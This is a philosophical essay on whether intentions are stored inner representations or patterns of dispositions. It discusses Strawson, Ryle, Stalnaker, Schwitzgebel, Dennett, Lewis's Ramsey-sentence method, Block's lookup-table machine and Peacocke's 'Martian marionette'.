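In chapter 3 of *Individuals* (1959), P. F. Strawson considered what sort of thing has mental states. We say of the same woman that she is tall and that she is worried. He asked why we ascribe states of consciousness to anything, and why we ascribe them to the very thing that has a height and a weight. In *Mental Reality*, his son Galen Strawson starts instead from the assumption that all the main candidates for mental phenomena are in the head.

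On Descartes' view, the worry belongs to a mind and the height to a body. Strawson's objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* explains, starts from the principle that a person can ascribe experiences to herself only if she is prepared to ascribe them to others. To do that, she must be able to pick those others out, and nobody can pick out minds that are not in space. So whatever has the experiences must be something she can find among the other things in the world.

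Strawson also rejected the view that experiences have no owner and that people only imagine one because each person's experiences depend on a particular body. Bayne (2001) sets out the argument in *Strawson on Persons (1959)*. Someone who holds this view wants to say that all his experiences happen to depend on body B. He can't say that all experiences depend on B, because other people's don't. If by "my experiences" he just means the ones that depend on B, he is only saying that the experiences that depend on B depend on B. So he needs the idea of an owner to state his theory.

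Strawson concluded that the concept of a person is primitive. He thought that a person is a single individual to whom we can apply both mental and physical descriptions, and that we can't explain the concept by starting with a mind and adding a body. An article in Philosophy Now quotes his later statement that a person's history is that of "one two-sided thing". In one of his examples, the depression a man feels is the same depression that other people observe in his behaviour.

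These arguments are about who has experiences, and someone could accept them all and still believe in inner representations of trains. D. H. Mellor applied them to propositional attitudes in his half of Boden and Mellor's *What is Computational Psychology?*. He followed Strawson in taking attitudes to be properties of whole people, and added that people, rather than their brains or parts of their brains, represent what they believe and want. Some psychologists describe the optic nerve as computing with representations of light, but Mellor denied that these could be beliefs of the nerve. A belief leads to action only in combination with a desire. The woman's belief that the bus has failed makes her hail a taxi because she wants to catch the train, and would make her go back to bed if she didn't. The nerve's response to light produces its output without being combined with a desire, so calling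 it a belief either says nothing or credits the nerve with a structure it lacks. Mellor allowed that the nerve's responses might be representations of some other kind.

This is persuasive, but Fodor never said that an inner sentence believes or intends anything. On his theory, the woman herself intends to catch the train, and she does so because her brain processes a sentence in the right way. He could agree with Strawson and Mellor that the intention is hers and still disagree with them about what having it consists in.

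Lynne Rudder Baker did challenge Fodor on that point. In *Explaining Attitudes* (1995), she used the name "Standard View" for the thesis that beliefs, if there are any, are brain states. The qualifier "if there are any" allows the thesis to include people who deny that there are beliefs because the brain contains no suitable states. Baker held instead that whether a person has a belief depends on what the person would do, say and think in various circumstances, and that no particular brain state has to correspond to it. On her view, failing to find a separate brain state for each belief would be no more reason to deny that people have beliefs than the bank's lack of running totals would be to deny that anyone was overdrawn.

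### Looking inward and looking outward

In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Simon Blackburn argued that people who are deliberating normally attend to the things they are deciding about. A woman may think about a train and a meeting, for example, and her desires show in which facts about them matter to her. The desires are not usually further facts that she takes into account. Blackburn was rejecting an account on which a person looks inward, finds several desires, and chooses from a position above them which to act on. People may be tempted to think of desires as inner objects because they seem to come across them in this way when deciding what to do. His main opponents here were followers of Kant, who believe a reasoner can stand back from all her desires at once.

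There are exceptions, such as a smoker trying to quit, who may treat her craving as an obstacle, much as she would treat a bad knee. And a representationalist can accept nearly everything Blackburn says about deliberation, because inner representations might guide the woman's deliberation while her attention is on the timetable. His argument rules out only the idea that ordinary deliberation makes us directly aware of those representations.

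Blackburn's "Losing Your Mind" (1991), whose subtitle mentions "folk burglar prevention", discusses how everyday psychology relates to physics. Burglar prevention is a helpful comparison. A house may be hard to burgle because of a dog, a strong lock or a neighbour who never goes out. Physicists have no term for what these have in common, but nobody concludes that all houses are equally easy to burgle. Being hard to burgle is a condition of the whole house, although in each case we can point to what makes it so.

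Strawson and Blackburn both reject the picture of a self that stands apart from the living person and has mental states as its private contents, but they do not belong to one school. Strawson's argument about persons and Blackburn's argument about deliberation start from different questions, and either could fail without damaging the other.

### If an intention is not an object, how does it move her?

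Davidson's challenge remains. If the woman hailed the taxi because she intended to catch the train, and her intention is not an item inside her, what caused her to hail it? The critics give different answers.

Mellor answered that causes are facts. In his view, the basic way to state a cause is "*Q* because *P*", where *P* and *Q* are whole sentences. So "she hailed a taxi because she intended to catch the 8:10" relates two facts, and both can be facts about the same woman. In one of Mellor's examples, a man dies because he plays squash, and playing squash is fatal for him because he has a weak heart. The heart's weakness helps to explain his death, but it isn't another object in his chest in addition to the heart. Mellor also distinguished changes in a person as a whole from changes in parts of her. When a car accelerates, parts of it move, including some in the carburettor, but none of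 those movements is the car's acceleration. In the same way, events in the woman's brain bring about her change of mind, but none of them is her change of mind.

Mellor required that a cause make its effect more probable than it would otherwise have been. The rain is a problem for this requirement, since the woman might have taken the taxi anyway to keep her coat dry. Like a defender of program explanation, Mellor could reply by pointing to more specific effects, such as her asking for the station.

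Strawson was more relaxed about the question. *Strawson, Peter* (2010), a set of reading notes on chapter 3 of his *Skepticism and Naturalism* (1985), describes his idea that we can tell two stories about a person, a physical one and a personal one. Perhaps someone could tell a complete physical story about the woman's morning, but it would leave out everything "humanly interesting". It would let us predict the movement of her arm without explaining her action, because explanations of actions belong to the personal story. Strawson accepted that the stories were connected and was content to speak of the physical realisation of the mental, but he declined to say whether mental events were identical with physical ones.

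So Strawson did not deny that something in the woman's brain underlies her intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his outlook a relaxed realism, on which thoughts and colours are real whether or not anyone can reduce them to something in physics. This view is attractive because it doesn't require us to give up any well-established fact. But the woman's arm went up only once, and that movement is part of both the explanation in terms of her plans and the one in terms of her nerves. Saying that both explanations are legitimate, as Strawson does, doesn't show how they fit together.

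Hunter rejects the demand altogether. In his view, believing something changes what reasons a person has for using the capacities she already has, but doesn't change her powers, capacities or dispositions. The woman could always raise her arm and shout, and when she comes to believe that the bus isn't coming, she is in a position to do so in light of that possibility. Hunter thinks it was unfortunate that Ryle explained belief in terms of dispositions, because standard dispositions, such as solubility, do affect what a thing can cause.

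This leaves Hunter with serious difficulties. It seems plain that learning about the bus changes what the woman is disposed to do, since a minute earlier she was standing quietly at the stop. His account of desire is also hard to accept. He holds that wanting is just lacking something one needs to be good in some way, and that a person acts when she knows or believes that she wants something. But a man who needs more exercise to be healthy may have no wish to take any, and a woman may want to catch a train that she would be no worse for missing. Hunter's use of "want" is closer to the old-fashioned sense in which a neglected garden wants watering. One can accept his case against reification without agreeing with him on these points.

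### Do ordinary people believe in inner causes?

Some philosophers argue that if the brain has no separate states for beliefs, there are no beliefs. This argument assumes that when ordinary people explain what someone does by what she believes, they are positing inner causes. If they aren't, the idea that beliefs are inner objects comes from the philosophers rather than from ordinary people.

Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, calls this claim "Davidson's dogma" and argues that nobody has given good grounds for it. Fodor and Paul Churchland both relied on it, Fodor to argue that beliefs exist and Churchland to argue that they don't. Fodor simply stipulated it, remarking that squabbling about intuitions struck him as vulgar. Curry acknowledges that the dogma goes further than Davidson did, since Davidson thought that beliefs were dispositions and that some other event triggered the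 action.

Curry uses the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between two kinds of causation, dependence and production. One event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. One event produces another if it helps to generate it through some process or mechanism. Suppose Curry's niece confesses to her mother that she did something wrong, and he explains this by saying that she believes her mother loves her unconditionally. He implies that she would not have confessed without that belief, which is a claim about dependence. He also fits the confession into a pattern that includes telling her mother about everything important and feeling safe with her. According to Curry, he can do all this without assuming that her belief is part of the mechanism that produced her confession.

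Curry follows Dennett in separating the folk craft of attributing beliefs from the folk theory people offer about it. People might still say, if asked, that beliefs are cogs, but make no use of this mechanical theory of the mind when working out why a friend is late. Similarly, many cyclists who steer well would give a wrong account of how they do it.

Psychologists have studied this craft for decades, most famously by testing whether children understand that someone else can be mistaken. In a typical test, a child watches a character put chocolate in a cupboard and leave, then sees someone else move it. Most children from about the age of four say the character will look in the cupboard where he left it. They understand that he has a false belief, but nothing in their answer suggests that they think of the belief as an object inside him. Curry complains that psychologists in this field often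 cite Davidson for the assumption that people think of beliefs as inner causes, without testing it. He thinks recent experiments fit better with Ryle's suggestion that people treat beliefs as patterns of living.

A lack of evidence for the dogma is not evidence against it. Curry also grants that belief explanations may sometimes point indirectly to inner events, as long as that is not their main function. Even so, he has found a weakness in Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument. They use the examples of Henry, Alice and Clouseau to persuade us that everyday psychology posits separate inner causes, but if Curry is right, their argument rests on the philosophers' own intuitions about how to describe the cases.

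### What an argument from language cannot rule out

When ordinary people talk about intentions and desires, they may be talking about something whose nature they don't know. For centuries, people said that someone "had consumption" when she coughed and wasted away. The phrase was no better evidence of an object inside her than "had a limp". But in 1882 Robert Koch announced that he had found the bacterium that causes the disease, which we now call tuberculosis. A philosopher in 1850 who argued from the grammar of "having consumption" that there was nothing inside the patients to find would have been wrong.

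Most of the critics can accept this. Strawson spoke of physical realisation, and Curry says that Fodor may turn out to be right about how cognition works. The critics can add that tuberculosis is a condition of the patient, not of the bacterium, so even here we should not confuse the condition with what explains it.

They have a better answer, which is that Koch's discovery gave doctors a reason to withdraw the diagnosis from a patient who had the cough and the wasting but not the bacterium. Suppose neuroscientists examine the woman's brain and find no separate state that corresponds to catching the 8:10. She has set her alarm and turned down breakfast, and when the bus fails she looks for a taxi. Baker would expect us to keep saying, correctly, that she intends to catch the train. Ramsey, Stich and Garon think that such a finding, if it held for human memory generally, would show that nobody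 had ever believed or wanted anything. Koch's discovery is a good model for intentions only if we would treat a missing brain state as doctors treat a missing bacterium, and it is hard to imagine the woman's friend doing so.

The artificial agent that Bratman, Israel and Pollack designed seems to favour the representationalist, because its intentions are stored entries, as step 4 claims. But a copy of such an entry on a memory stick in a drawer is not an intention. The entry counts as an intention only because the rest of the machine uses it to rule out options and look for means. Fodor would agree, since he too thought that a sentence had to play the right causal role. The remaining disagreement is about whether an agent could rule out the same options and look for the same means without any such entry, and still have the intention. Critics who say it could must explain what having the intention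 would then consist in.

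## What is an intention if it is a way of being disposed to act?

If the woman's intention to catch the 8:10 is a readiness to act, think and feel in certain ways, we need to know which ways. Philosophers disagree about this, and some of their answers distinguish an intention from a strong desire better than others do.

### Tendencies and abilities

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that when we call a man vain, or say that he knows French, we are saying what he tends to do or is able to do, not describing hidden events behind his behaviour. Knowing French is an ability, so a man can know it for years without speaking it. Vanity is a tendency, so a man who could boast but never felt like it wouldn't be vain. The woman is already able to catch the 8:10 on any weekday, so if Ryle's approach is right, forming her intention changes what she tends to do.

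A single tendency can show itself in many ways. Ryle described a skater who believes the ice is dangerously thin. She says so, and objects when others deny it. She also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents and warns other people. If she announced that the ice was thin and then skated happily across the middle, we would wonder whether she believed it.

Ryle thought that dispositions also explain actions. A glass may break because a stone hit it and because it was brittle. Ryle compared explaining a man's boast by his vanity to explaining the break by the brittleness. When the man sees a chance of being admired, he does whatever he thinks will win admiration, and the boast fits this pattern.

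Ryle wanted to map how we already use words like "vain" and "believe". He compared a philosopher to a mapmaker and ordinary speakers to villagers, who walk to the church every week without thinking but find it hard to read a map of the route. Textbooks often call him a behaviourist, meaning someone who believes that we can translate statements about minds into statements about behaviour, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* rejects this label because he was not looking for definitions.

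### Acting as if one's beliefs were true

In his 1984 book *Inquiry*, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), Robert Stalnaker defines desire and belief as dispositions to act. On his account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

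The definition of desire mentions beliefs because people make mistakes. Suppose the 8:10 now leaves from platform 5, but the woman thinks it still leaves from platform 2. She walks to platform 2 and misses her train. She did want to catch it, and Stalnaker's definition gives this result, because walking to platform 2 would have got her onto the train if she had been right.

However, her walk would also make sense if she wanted to miss the 8:10 and knew it left from platform 5. Stalnaker therefore added that beliefs, unlike desires, normally depend on the facts they are about. If the woman has just read an old timetable that gives platform 2, we have reason to think she believes the train leaves from there.

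This account explains desire but not yet intention. The woman would also like to have breakfast with her friend, though she isn't going to. Stalnaker could say that she is disposed to go to breakfast but that a stronger disposition masks this one, as thick packing masks the fragility of a glass. But her two desires would then differ only in strength, and as Bratman pointed out, a person can want something more than anything else and still not have settled on doing it.

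### Matching a profile

*A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) gives an account meant to cover every attitude, including intending, with the motto that to have an attitude is "to live a certain way". On this account, each attitude has a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that ordinary people would regard as characteristic of it. For the most part, someone has the attitude if her dispositions match the stereotype well enough and in the right respects.

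A stereotype contains three kinds of dispositions: to behave, to have experiences and to think. One of Schwitzgebel's examples of an attitude is intending to move to Hawaii. A woman who intends this might look at job advertisements in Honolulu, feel uneasy when her landlord offers her a three-year lease, and assume that she won't be around for next winter's choir concert. These dispositions hold only when other things are equal. If she had a high fever, she might not look at any advertisements, but she would still intend to move.

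Schwitzgebel compares attitudes to personality traits. Being extraverted is just having enough of the dispositions people associate with extraverts, such as enjoying parties and talking a lot, and many people are extraverted in some respects and not in others. He thinks attitudes are often like this too. In one of his examples, Juliet, a white philosophy professor, sincerely maintains that people of all races are equally beautiful, but her quick, unguarded reactions favour white faces. Schwitzgebel says she "kind of" finds all races equally beautiful. Once we have described how she is disposed to react, there is no further fact to discover. We could say the same of a man who has told everyone he is leaving his job and has drafted his resignation letter, but keeps agreeing to lead projects that will last for years.

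Schwitzgebel also describes a case in which someone has the inner representation without the dispositions. A future brain scanner finds a sentence in Andi's brain, stored as a belief, meaning that giraffes are born six feet tall. But Andi would guess that newborn giraffes are no more than three feet tall, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper corrected her. Schwitzgebel thinks we would rightly deny that she believes they are born six feet tall. A follower of Fodor can reply that a sentence with so little influence on Andi doesn't play the causal role of a belief. Schwitzgebel responds by asking how far a given theory allows inner structure and dispositions to diverge, and he bets that wherever they do, we would do better to attribute beliefs based on the dispositions.

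### The goals that make sense of what an agent does

Dennett's account starts from how we predict behaviour. We can predict what an alarm clock will do from its physics, but it is much easier to assume that it will work as its designer meant it to. Neither method is much use for predicting a chess opponent, so we ask what she wants and what she can see on the board, and expect her to do what would be sensible in her position. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He held that anything whose behaviour we can predict well this way really does have beliefs and desires. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out, he avoids crediting thermometers with beliefs by requiring that the intentional stance do better than treating the thing as a physical system or an artefact.

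In a review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Dennett recalled a conversation with the designer of a chess program. The designer criticised a rival program because "it thinks it should get its queen out early", and people who retell the story often say that the program *wants* to. This was useful to know because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program resembled an instruction to get the queen out early.

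Suppose such a program is written to favor positions in which its pieces can move to many squares. The queen can reach more squares than any other piece, so the program will often bring the queen out early in the game, even though no line of its code mentions the opening or singles out that piece.

In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor replied that a rule can describe what a machine does without the machine having any attitude towards that rule. His theory required the program to represent the positions and moves it compares, which it did. If he was right, the program has no thoughts or desires about getting its queen out early and merely tends to do so. Dennett would say the designer meant only this tendency.

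Dennett insisted that such patterns are real and not just convenient fictions. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he proposed that data contain a real pattern if one can describe them more briefly than by listing every item, even if the shorter description gets a few items wrong. The pattern is there whether or not anyone notices it. In an earlier paper, he imagined a Martian who can calculate the movement of every particle in a house where a woman is on the phone. Her husband tells her that he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human who hears her end of the call predicts that two people will arrive within the hour, one carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by an enormous calculation and can't understand how the human did it so easily. Dennett concluded that the Martian was missing a real pattern in human behavior.

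### An intention written out as conditionals

We can test these accounts by listing what the woman is disposed to do the evening before her journey and comparing her with someone who wants to catch the 8:10 just as much but hasn't decided to.

| If this happens | A woman who intends to catch the 8:10 | A woman who only wants to |
|---|---|---|
| She learns that the fare has gone up slightly | keeps to her decision | weighs it with everything else |
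| She hears that the line has closed | reconsiders | loses interest in the train |
| A friend suggests breakfast at eight | says no without comparing the two | compares the two |
| She remembers that she has no way to get to the station | works out how to get there | may not give it any thought |
| A colleague asks when she will arrive | gives a time | says that she hasn't decided |

The first two rows describe how an intention settles a question, the first role Bratman gave it. The third describes how it rules out incompatible options, and the fourth how it prompts reasoning about means. So a dispositionalist can distinguish intending from wanting, but needs dispositions to think as well as to act. An observer who saw only that both women eventually boarded the train wouldn't know which of them had intended to the night before.

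The chess program fits a list like this poorly. If moving a bishop would give it one more square than moving the queen, it moves the bishop. It hasn't settled on bringing the queen out, and it doesn't reject other options in order to do so. Bringing the queen out early may be one of its goals in the broad sense, but it isn't an intention.

A very strong desire can look like an intention. A woman who longed to be on the 8:10 might turn down breakfast instantly. But her behavior depends on how strong the longing is. If it faded overnight, she would have no reason to get up, whereas someone who had decided to go would need a reason to change her mind.

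Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues that many intentions are too abstract to be dispositions. Someone may decide to do a master's degree in law before having any idea how to go about it. No particular kind of behaviour counts as doing a master's degree, so she doesn't yet seem disposed to do anything. Schlosser concludes that she must represent her goal. This is a serious problem for anyone who allows only dispositions to behave. But the prospective student is already disposed to wonder which universities offer the degree and to see a job offer in another country as a difficulty, as Bratman's roles would lead us to expect. Schlosser is right that a behaviourist can't account for such thinking, especially when it takes the form of inner speech or mental images. Schwitzgebel can, because he also allows dispositions to have thoughts and experiences.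 A dispositionalist can even agree that imagining a courtroom involves representing one, since this wouldn't make the intention itself a representation.

Conditionals don't so easily capture Bratman's point that a person whose intentions conflict is open to criticism, because no list of what she would do implies that she ought to do anything. The dispositionalist can reply that anyone who treats a plan as settled, and relies on it in making further plans, will defeat her own purposes if her plans conflict. This explains why consistency matters to people with such dispositions. But representationalists also have to explain where the "ought" comes from, since a sentence in the woman's brain doesn't imply that she ought to be consistent either.

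### Going round in a circle

Every line of the table depends on the woman's other attitudes. She will work out how to get to the station only if she believes that the train will be running. She will give her colleague an honest answer only if she doesn't want to keep her plans secret. Ryle's account of vanity also relies on a further attitude, since the vain man does whatever he *thinks* will win admiration. If we try to define the woman's beliefs and desires by conditionals, we will have to mention her intentions again. According to Schlosser, philosophers widely regard this circularity as the most devastating problem for behaviourism. Adding "other things being equal" doesn't help, because part of what makes a state an intention is how it combines with beliefs and desires.

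In 1972 David Lewis showed how to define all such states at once. He adapted a technique named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and illustrated it with a detective who gathers everyone in the drawing room and announces that X, Y and Z murdered Mr Body. The detective goes on to tell a long story about what X, Y and Z did to one another and to the victim. He never says who they are, but if exactly three people fit the story, his listeners can work it out. Similarly, we can tell a story about intentions and beliefs without using those words. A very small version would go like this:

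1. Write down what we take to be true of the states. People who intend to catch the 8:10 tend to turn down invitations for eight o'clock. People who see a cancellation notice at the bus stop tend to believe that only a taxi will get them to the station in time. People who have both this intention and this belief tend to hail taxis.
2. Put *x* for the intention and *y* for the belief. People in state *x* tend to turn down invitations for eight o'clock. People who see the notice tend to go into state *y*. People in both states tend to hail taxis. Call all of this *R*(*x*, *y*).
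3. Say that there are two such states and that the woman is in the first. She intends to catch the 8:10 if and only if ∃*x*∃*y* (*R*(*x*, *y*) and she is in *x*), where "∃" means "there is".

The definition in step 3 doesn't use the words "intend" or "believe", so the circle is gone. (A complete version would also replace "see", and it would need far more states and clauses, since many things besides an intention to catch a train make people turn down breakfast.)

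Lewis was a functionalist, and philosophers have usually thought that only functionalists can use this method, because it refers to inner states that act together. Schlosser argues that a behaviourist can use it too, as long as *x* and *y* stand for whatever underlies the woman's dispositions. He thinks behaviourists and functionalists then disagree about whether these states are representations.

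A dispositionalist can accept this without conceding that an intention is a separate item. The definition uses different letters, *x* and *y*, but it doesn't require them to be in different places, or require that anyone could remove one and leave the rest of the mechanism untouched. For example, the agent that ran on a single dial had the train goal when its dial was at position A or B, and the letter goal when its dial was at A or C. Those are two different conditions of one dial.

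Some dispositionalists don't need Lewis's method. Schwitzgebel isn't trying to explain the mental in terms of something else, so he allows the stereotype of an intention to refer to beliefs. Dennett's interpreter assigns beliefs and desires together, choosing the set that makes the best sense of everything the agent does.

### Does psychology need stored beliefs?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue in *Against dispositionalism* that dispositionalists can't explain what psychologists have learned about how beliefs work. They discuss belief, but assume that a theory of belief will fit with theories of other attitudes. In their view, a belief is a relation to a stored representation, and the laws that psychologists discover determine which relation it is.

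One of their examples is as much about intentions as beliefs. In a card-sorting experiment from the 1950s, people took longer and made more mistakes when making a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts than when making a pile of spades and clubs, though the two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that the first description contains negations, so a person using it has to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before acting. They say that a dispositionalist can only report that some people are disposed to sort slowly, which is what we wanted to explain.

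This is a difficulty for Stalnaker because anything that tends to produce one of these piles tends to produce the other, so his definition doesn't distinguish wanting to make one from wanting to make the other. Schwitzgebel can distinguish the two aims, since people who had them would say different things to themselves as they worked. But he still needs something else to explain why one group is slower, and a representation containing negations is a very plausible explanation.

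Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely most heavily on evidence about how beliefs change. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs for a long time, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell someone else that it had been fun. Those paid $1 later said they had enjoyed the task more. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while the people paid $1 felt uncomfortable about having behaved badly for nothing, and eased that discomfort by coming to believe that the task hadn't been so dull. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that only stored beliefs, which can conflict with one another and cause discomfort, explain such results.

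The evidence is weaker than Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported a replication in 39 laboratories of a related experiment, in which people write an essay against their own opinion. Those who felt free to refuse were expected to change their minds more than those who didn't, but the replication found no significant difference between the two groups. Some other results have held up better, but not all of them count against dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum mention the "sleeper effect", in which a claim that someone rejected because of its source gradually becomes more convincing. They find it unclear how a disposition could grow stronger when nobody exercises it. But concrete's resistance to breaking is a disposition, and it increases for weeks after the concrete sets, whether or not anyone hits it.

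In 1993 Thomas Goschke and Julius Kuhl had people memorise descriptions of two everyday activities, such as laying a table, and then told them which one they would have to carry out. The participants recognised words from that description faster than words from the other. This suggests that the human brain keeps representations of intended actions especially accessible.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think such findings show what attitudes are, because we should accept the account of a thing's nature that its best scientific explanations give. They explain Juliet's case by proposing that she has stored two contradictory beliefs in separate parts of her memory. One guides what she says and plans, and the other guides her quick reactions. This explanation goes further than saying that she "kind of" finds all races equally beautiful, and experimenters could test its predictions.

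Schwitzgebel has replied by questioning whether the stored beliefs exist in anything like the form the theory needs. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he accuses representationalists of mistaking a cartoon sketch of the mind for the real thing. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) gives the latest version of part of the argument. He argues against the view that a person who believes something normally has a representation with exactly that content, that this representation is either present or absent, and that particular representations interact to produce each action.

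Suppose Cynthia knows there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the door of her fridge. She also believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there are fewer than a hundred bottles, that there is something cheap to drink in the kitchen, and so on. Schwitzgebel estimates that she has a billion such beliefs, and she can't have stored them all separately. Representationalists usually say she has stored a few core beliefs and could quickly derive the others, which they call tacit. Schwitzgebel objects that beliefs would then rarely match stored representations exactly.

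He also thinks this answer would give people too many beliefs. You probably know that a number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. So you can quickly derive that 112 is not divisible by 3, but you probably didn't believe it until you did the sum. The problem is worse for intentions. The woman can quickly derive from her plan that she will crease her coat on the train, but she doesn't intend to crease it.

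Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had already suggested a way to test what a person has stored. Other things being equal, inferring something takes longer than retrieving it, so someone who has stored only that there are eight planets should take longer to agree that there are fewer than 127. They admitted that there are exceptions, since an old password may take longer to recall than an easy inference takes to make. Schwitzgebel doubts that experimenters could separate such effects from the time it takes to understand the question. That seems too pessimistic about all future experiments, but he is right that nobody has drawn the line between core and tacit beliefs.

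Schwitzgebel's argument seriously weakens the idea that there is one stored item for each belief or intention, but it does much less to explain the card-sorting result. He leaves that to psychologists, since a dispositionalist can accept whatever mechanism they find, including one that uses representations. He denies only that having the attitude consists in having that mechanism.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that concedes too much, because the representations would then provide the whole explanation. But if psychological laws such as those about dissonance determine what believing is, then someone who never felt uncomfortable about a contradiction might have no beliefs. Ned Block pointed out in 1978 that a theory based on human psychology may exclude creatures whose minds work differently. For example, a visitor from another planet might have all the dispositions of someone who intends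 to catch the 8:10, but nothing in her brain like our stored representations. Schwitzgebel and Dennett would say that she intends to catch it, while Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would have to examine her brain before they could agree.

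## Can a system behave exactly as if it had a goal and still lack one?

Dispositionalists think that having an intention is having the right pattern of dispositions. If they are right, nothing can have one without the other. Philosophers have invented cases to show that each can occur without the other, but most of these cases challenge a narrower range of views than people tend to suppose.

### A machine that looks everything up

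In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could hold a typed conversation so well that a judge couldn't tell it from a person. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) argues against a view that grew out of this test. On that view, being intelligent, in the sense of being able to think at all, is just having the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. A paralysed person, or a clever person pretending to be stupid, still has this capacity and so counts as intelligent.

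Block imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which the second speaker always makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the judge's second sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares it with a chess player, Jones, who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

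The list would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, which contains about 10⁸⁰. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 1,000 choices for each word, so a 100-word conversation, which takes less than a minute to speak, could go in 1,000¹⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰ ways. Most of these are gibberish, but if only one in a trillion trillion made sense, that would leave 10²⁷⁶. The programmers could save space by storing a single reply to each thing the judge might say, but if fifty of the words are the judge's, they would still need up to 1,000⁵⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰ entries. Block's rough figure for an hour's conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

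Block doesn't think this matters. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute such a claim. But the size matters a great deal when we use behaviour as evidence. Nothing that fits inside a head could hold the list, so a person who replies sensibly to whatever we say must be producing her replies in some more economical way. (A very short test is another matter, since three positions give only a billion strings, which would fit on a phone.)

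Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by some method that avoids a combinatorial explosion. Block answered that this concedes his main point, because whether something is intelligent then depends partly on how it works inside. Block is right, and the concession is notable because Dennett usually relies on how well we can predict what a thing will do.

### Does the table have goals?

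Block's argument is about thinking in general, but he extends it to action by pointing out that an intelligent being's senses might register only finitely many differences, so a large enough table could in principle control a robot. Suppose such a robot sets an alarm for 6:30, turns down breakfast and hails a taxi when the bus doesn't come. It looks up each action in a list of possible histories. It hasn't ruled out breakfast in order to catch the 8:10 train, and it never works out how to get to the station. Nothing in it does what Bratman says intentions do, so it seems right to say that it doesn't intend to catch the train.

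Schwitzgebel can agree, because his patterns include dispositions to think and feel, and the robot presumably does neither. The case is more awkward for Stalnaker, who defines desire only in terms of actions and beliefs, and defines beliefs in terms of actions too.

It is less clear that the robot has no goal. Computers play some chess endings from complete tables, which cover every position with seven pieces or fewer. A program with such a table looks up a winning move whenever there is one, whatever its opponent has done. If a goal is just an outcome that behaviour aims at, it is hard to deny that this program's goal is checkmate. Yet the program doesn't compare moves by their results during the game. The people who made the table did that in advance, by working backwards from checkmates. The goal might really be theirs, although an identical table that arose by chance would win just as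 many games. The broad sense of "goal" probably covers even a program that only looks up its moves.

In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke described a human body with no brain, which a computer on Mars operates by remote control. The computer has a vast but finite list of conditionals specifying what a typical person would do, given a certain past and certain stimulation. Peacocke called the body a "Martian marionette" and said that it had no propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. He meant the case to refute the view that anything that behaves like a person with these attitudes must have them.

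The body in Peacocke's example seems to lack intentions because a list controls it, as in Block's machine, and not because the control comes from as far away as Mars. In a story by Dennett, surgeons move his brain to a vat and connect it to his body by radio, and he carries on making plans. If a Martian pilot steered the body in Peacocke's example with a joystick, there would be intentions behind its movements too, but they would be the pilot's.

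Galen Strawson gives a different explanation of what such machines lack. He imagines two machines without experience that ask and answer personal questions, one in a "kind" way and the other in a "heartless" way. He thinks we wouldn't say that the "kind" machine was really kind, because there is no one there. He holds that only beings capable of experience have mental properties, though he admits that this is an intuition he hasn't argued for. If he is right, a robot could have an elaborate inner organisation and still intend nothing. Block's machine can't help us choose between these explanations, because it presumably has neither the organisation nor the experience.

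Block allows that creatures whose minds work differently from ours can be intelligent. He concludes only that a very simple search through an enormous memory is not thinking. He says his machine lacks a certain "richness", and he wishes he could say more about what that is.

He also suspects that a computer would not be thinking if it calculated the path of every particle in your body and moved a robot accordingly. This is less convincing, because every part of your brain's organisation would have a counterpart in the simulation, whereas no part has one in the table.

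### Wanting without doing

Other cases are meant to show that someone can be in a mental state without the behaviour that usually goes with it. In "Brains and Behavior" (1965), Hilary Putnam imagined super-spartans, who feel pain as badly as anyone but never wince or cry out. If they mention the pain at all, they do so in a pleasant, even voice. He then imagined super-super-spartans, who won't even admit to being in pain, although one of them may be thinking that he will disgrace his family if he screams. Putnam was arguing against logical behaviourism, which textbooks often attribute to Ryle. He argued that if his story is coherent, "she is in pain" implies nothing about what she does, or even about what she would normally do.

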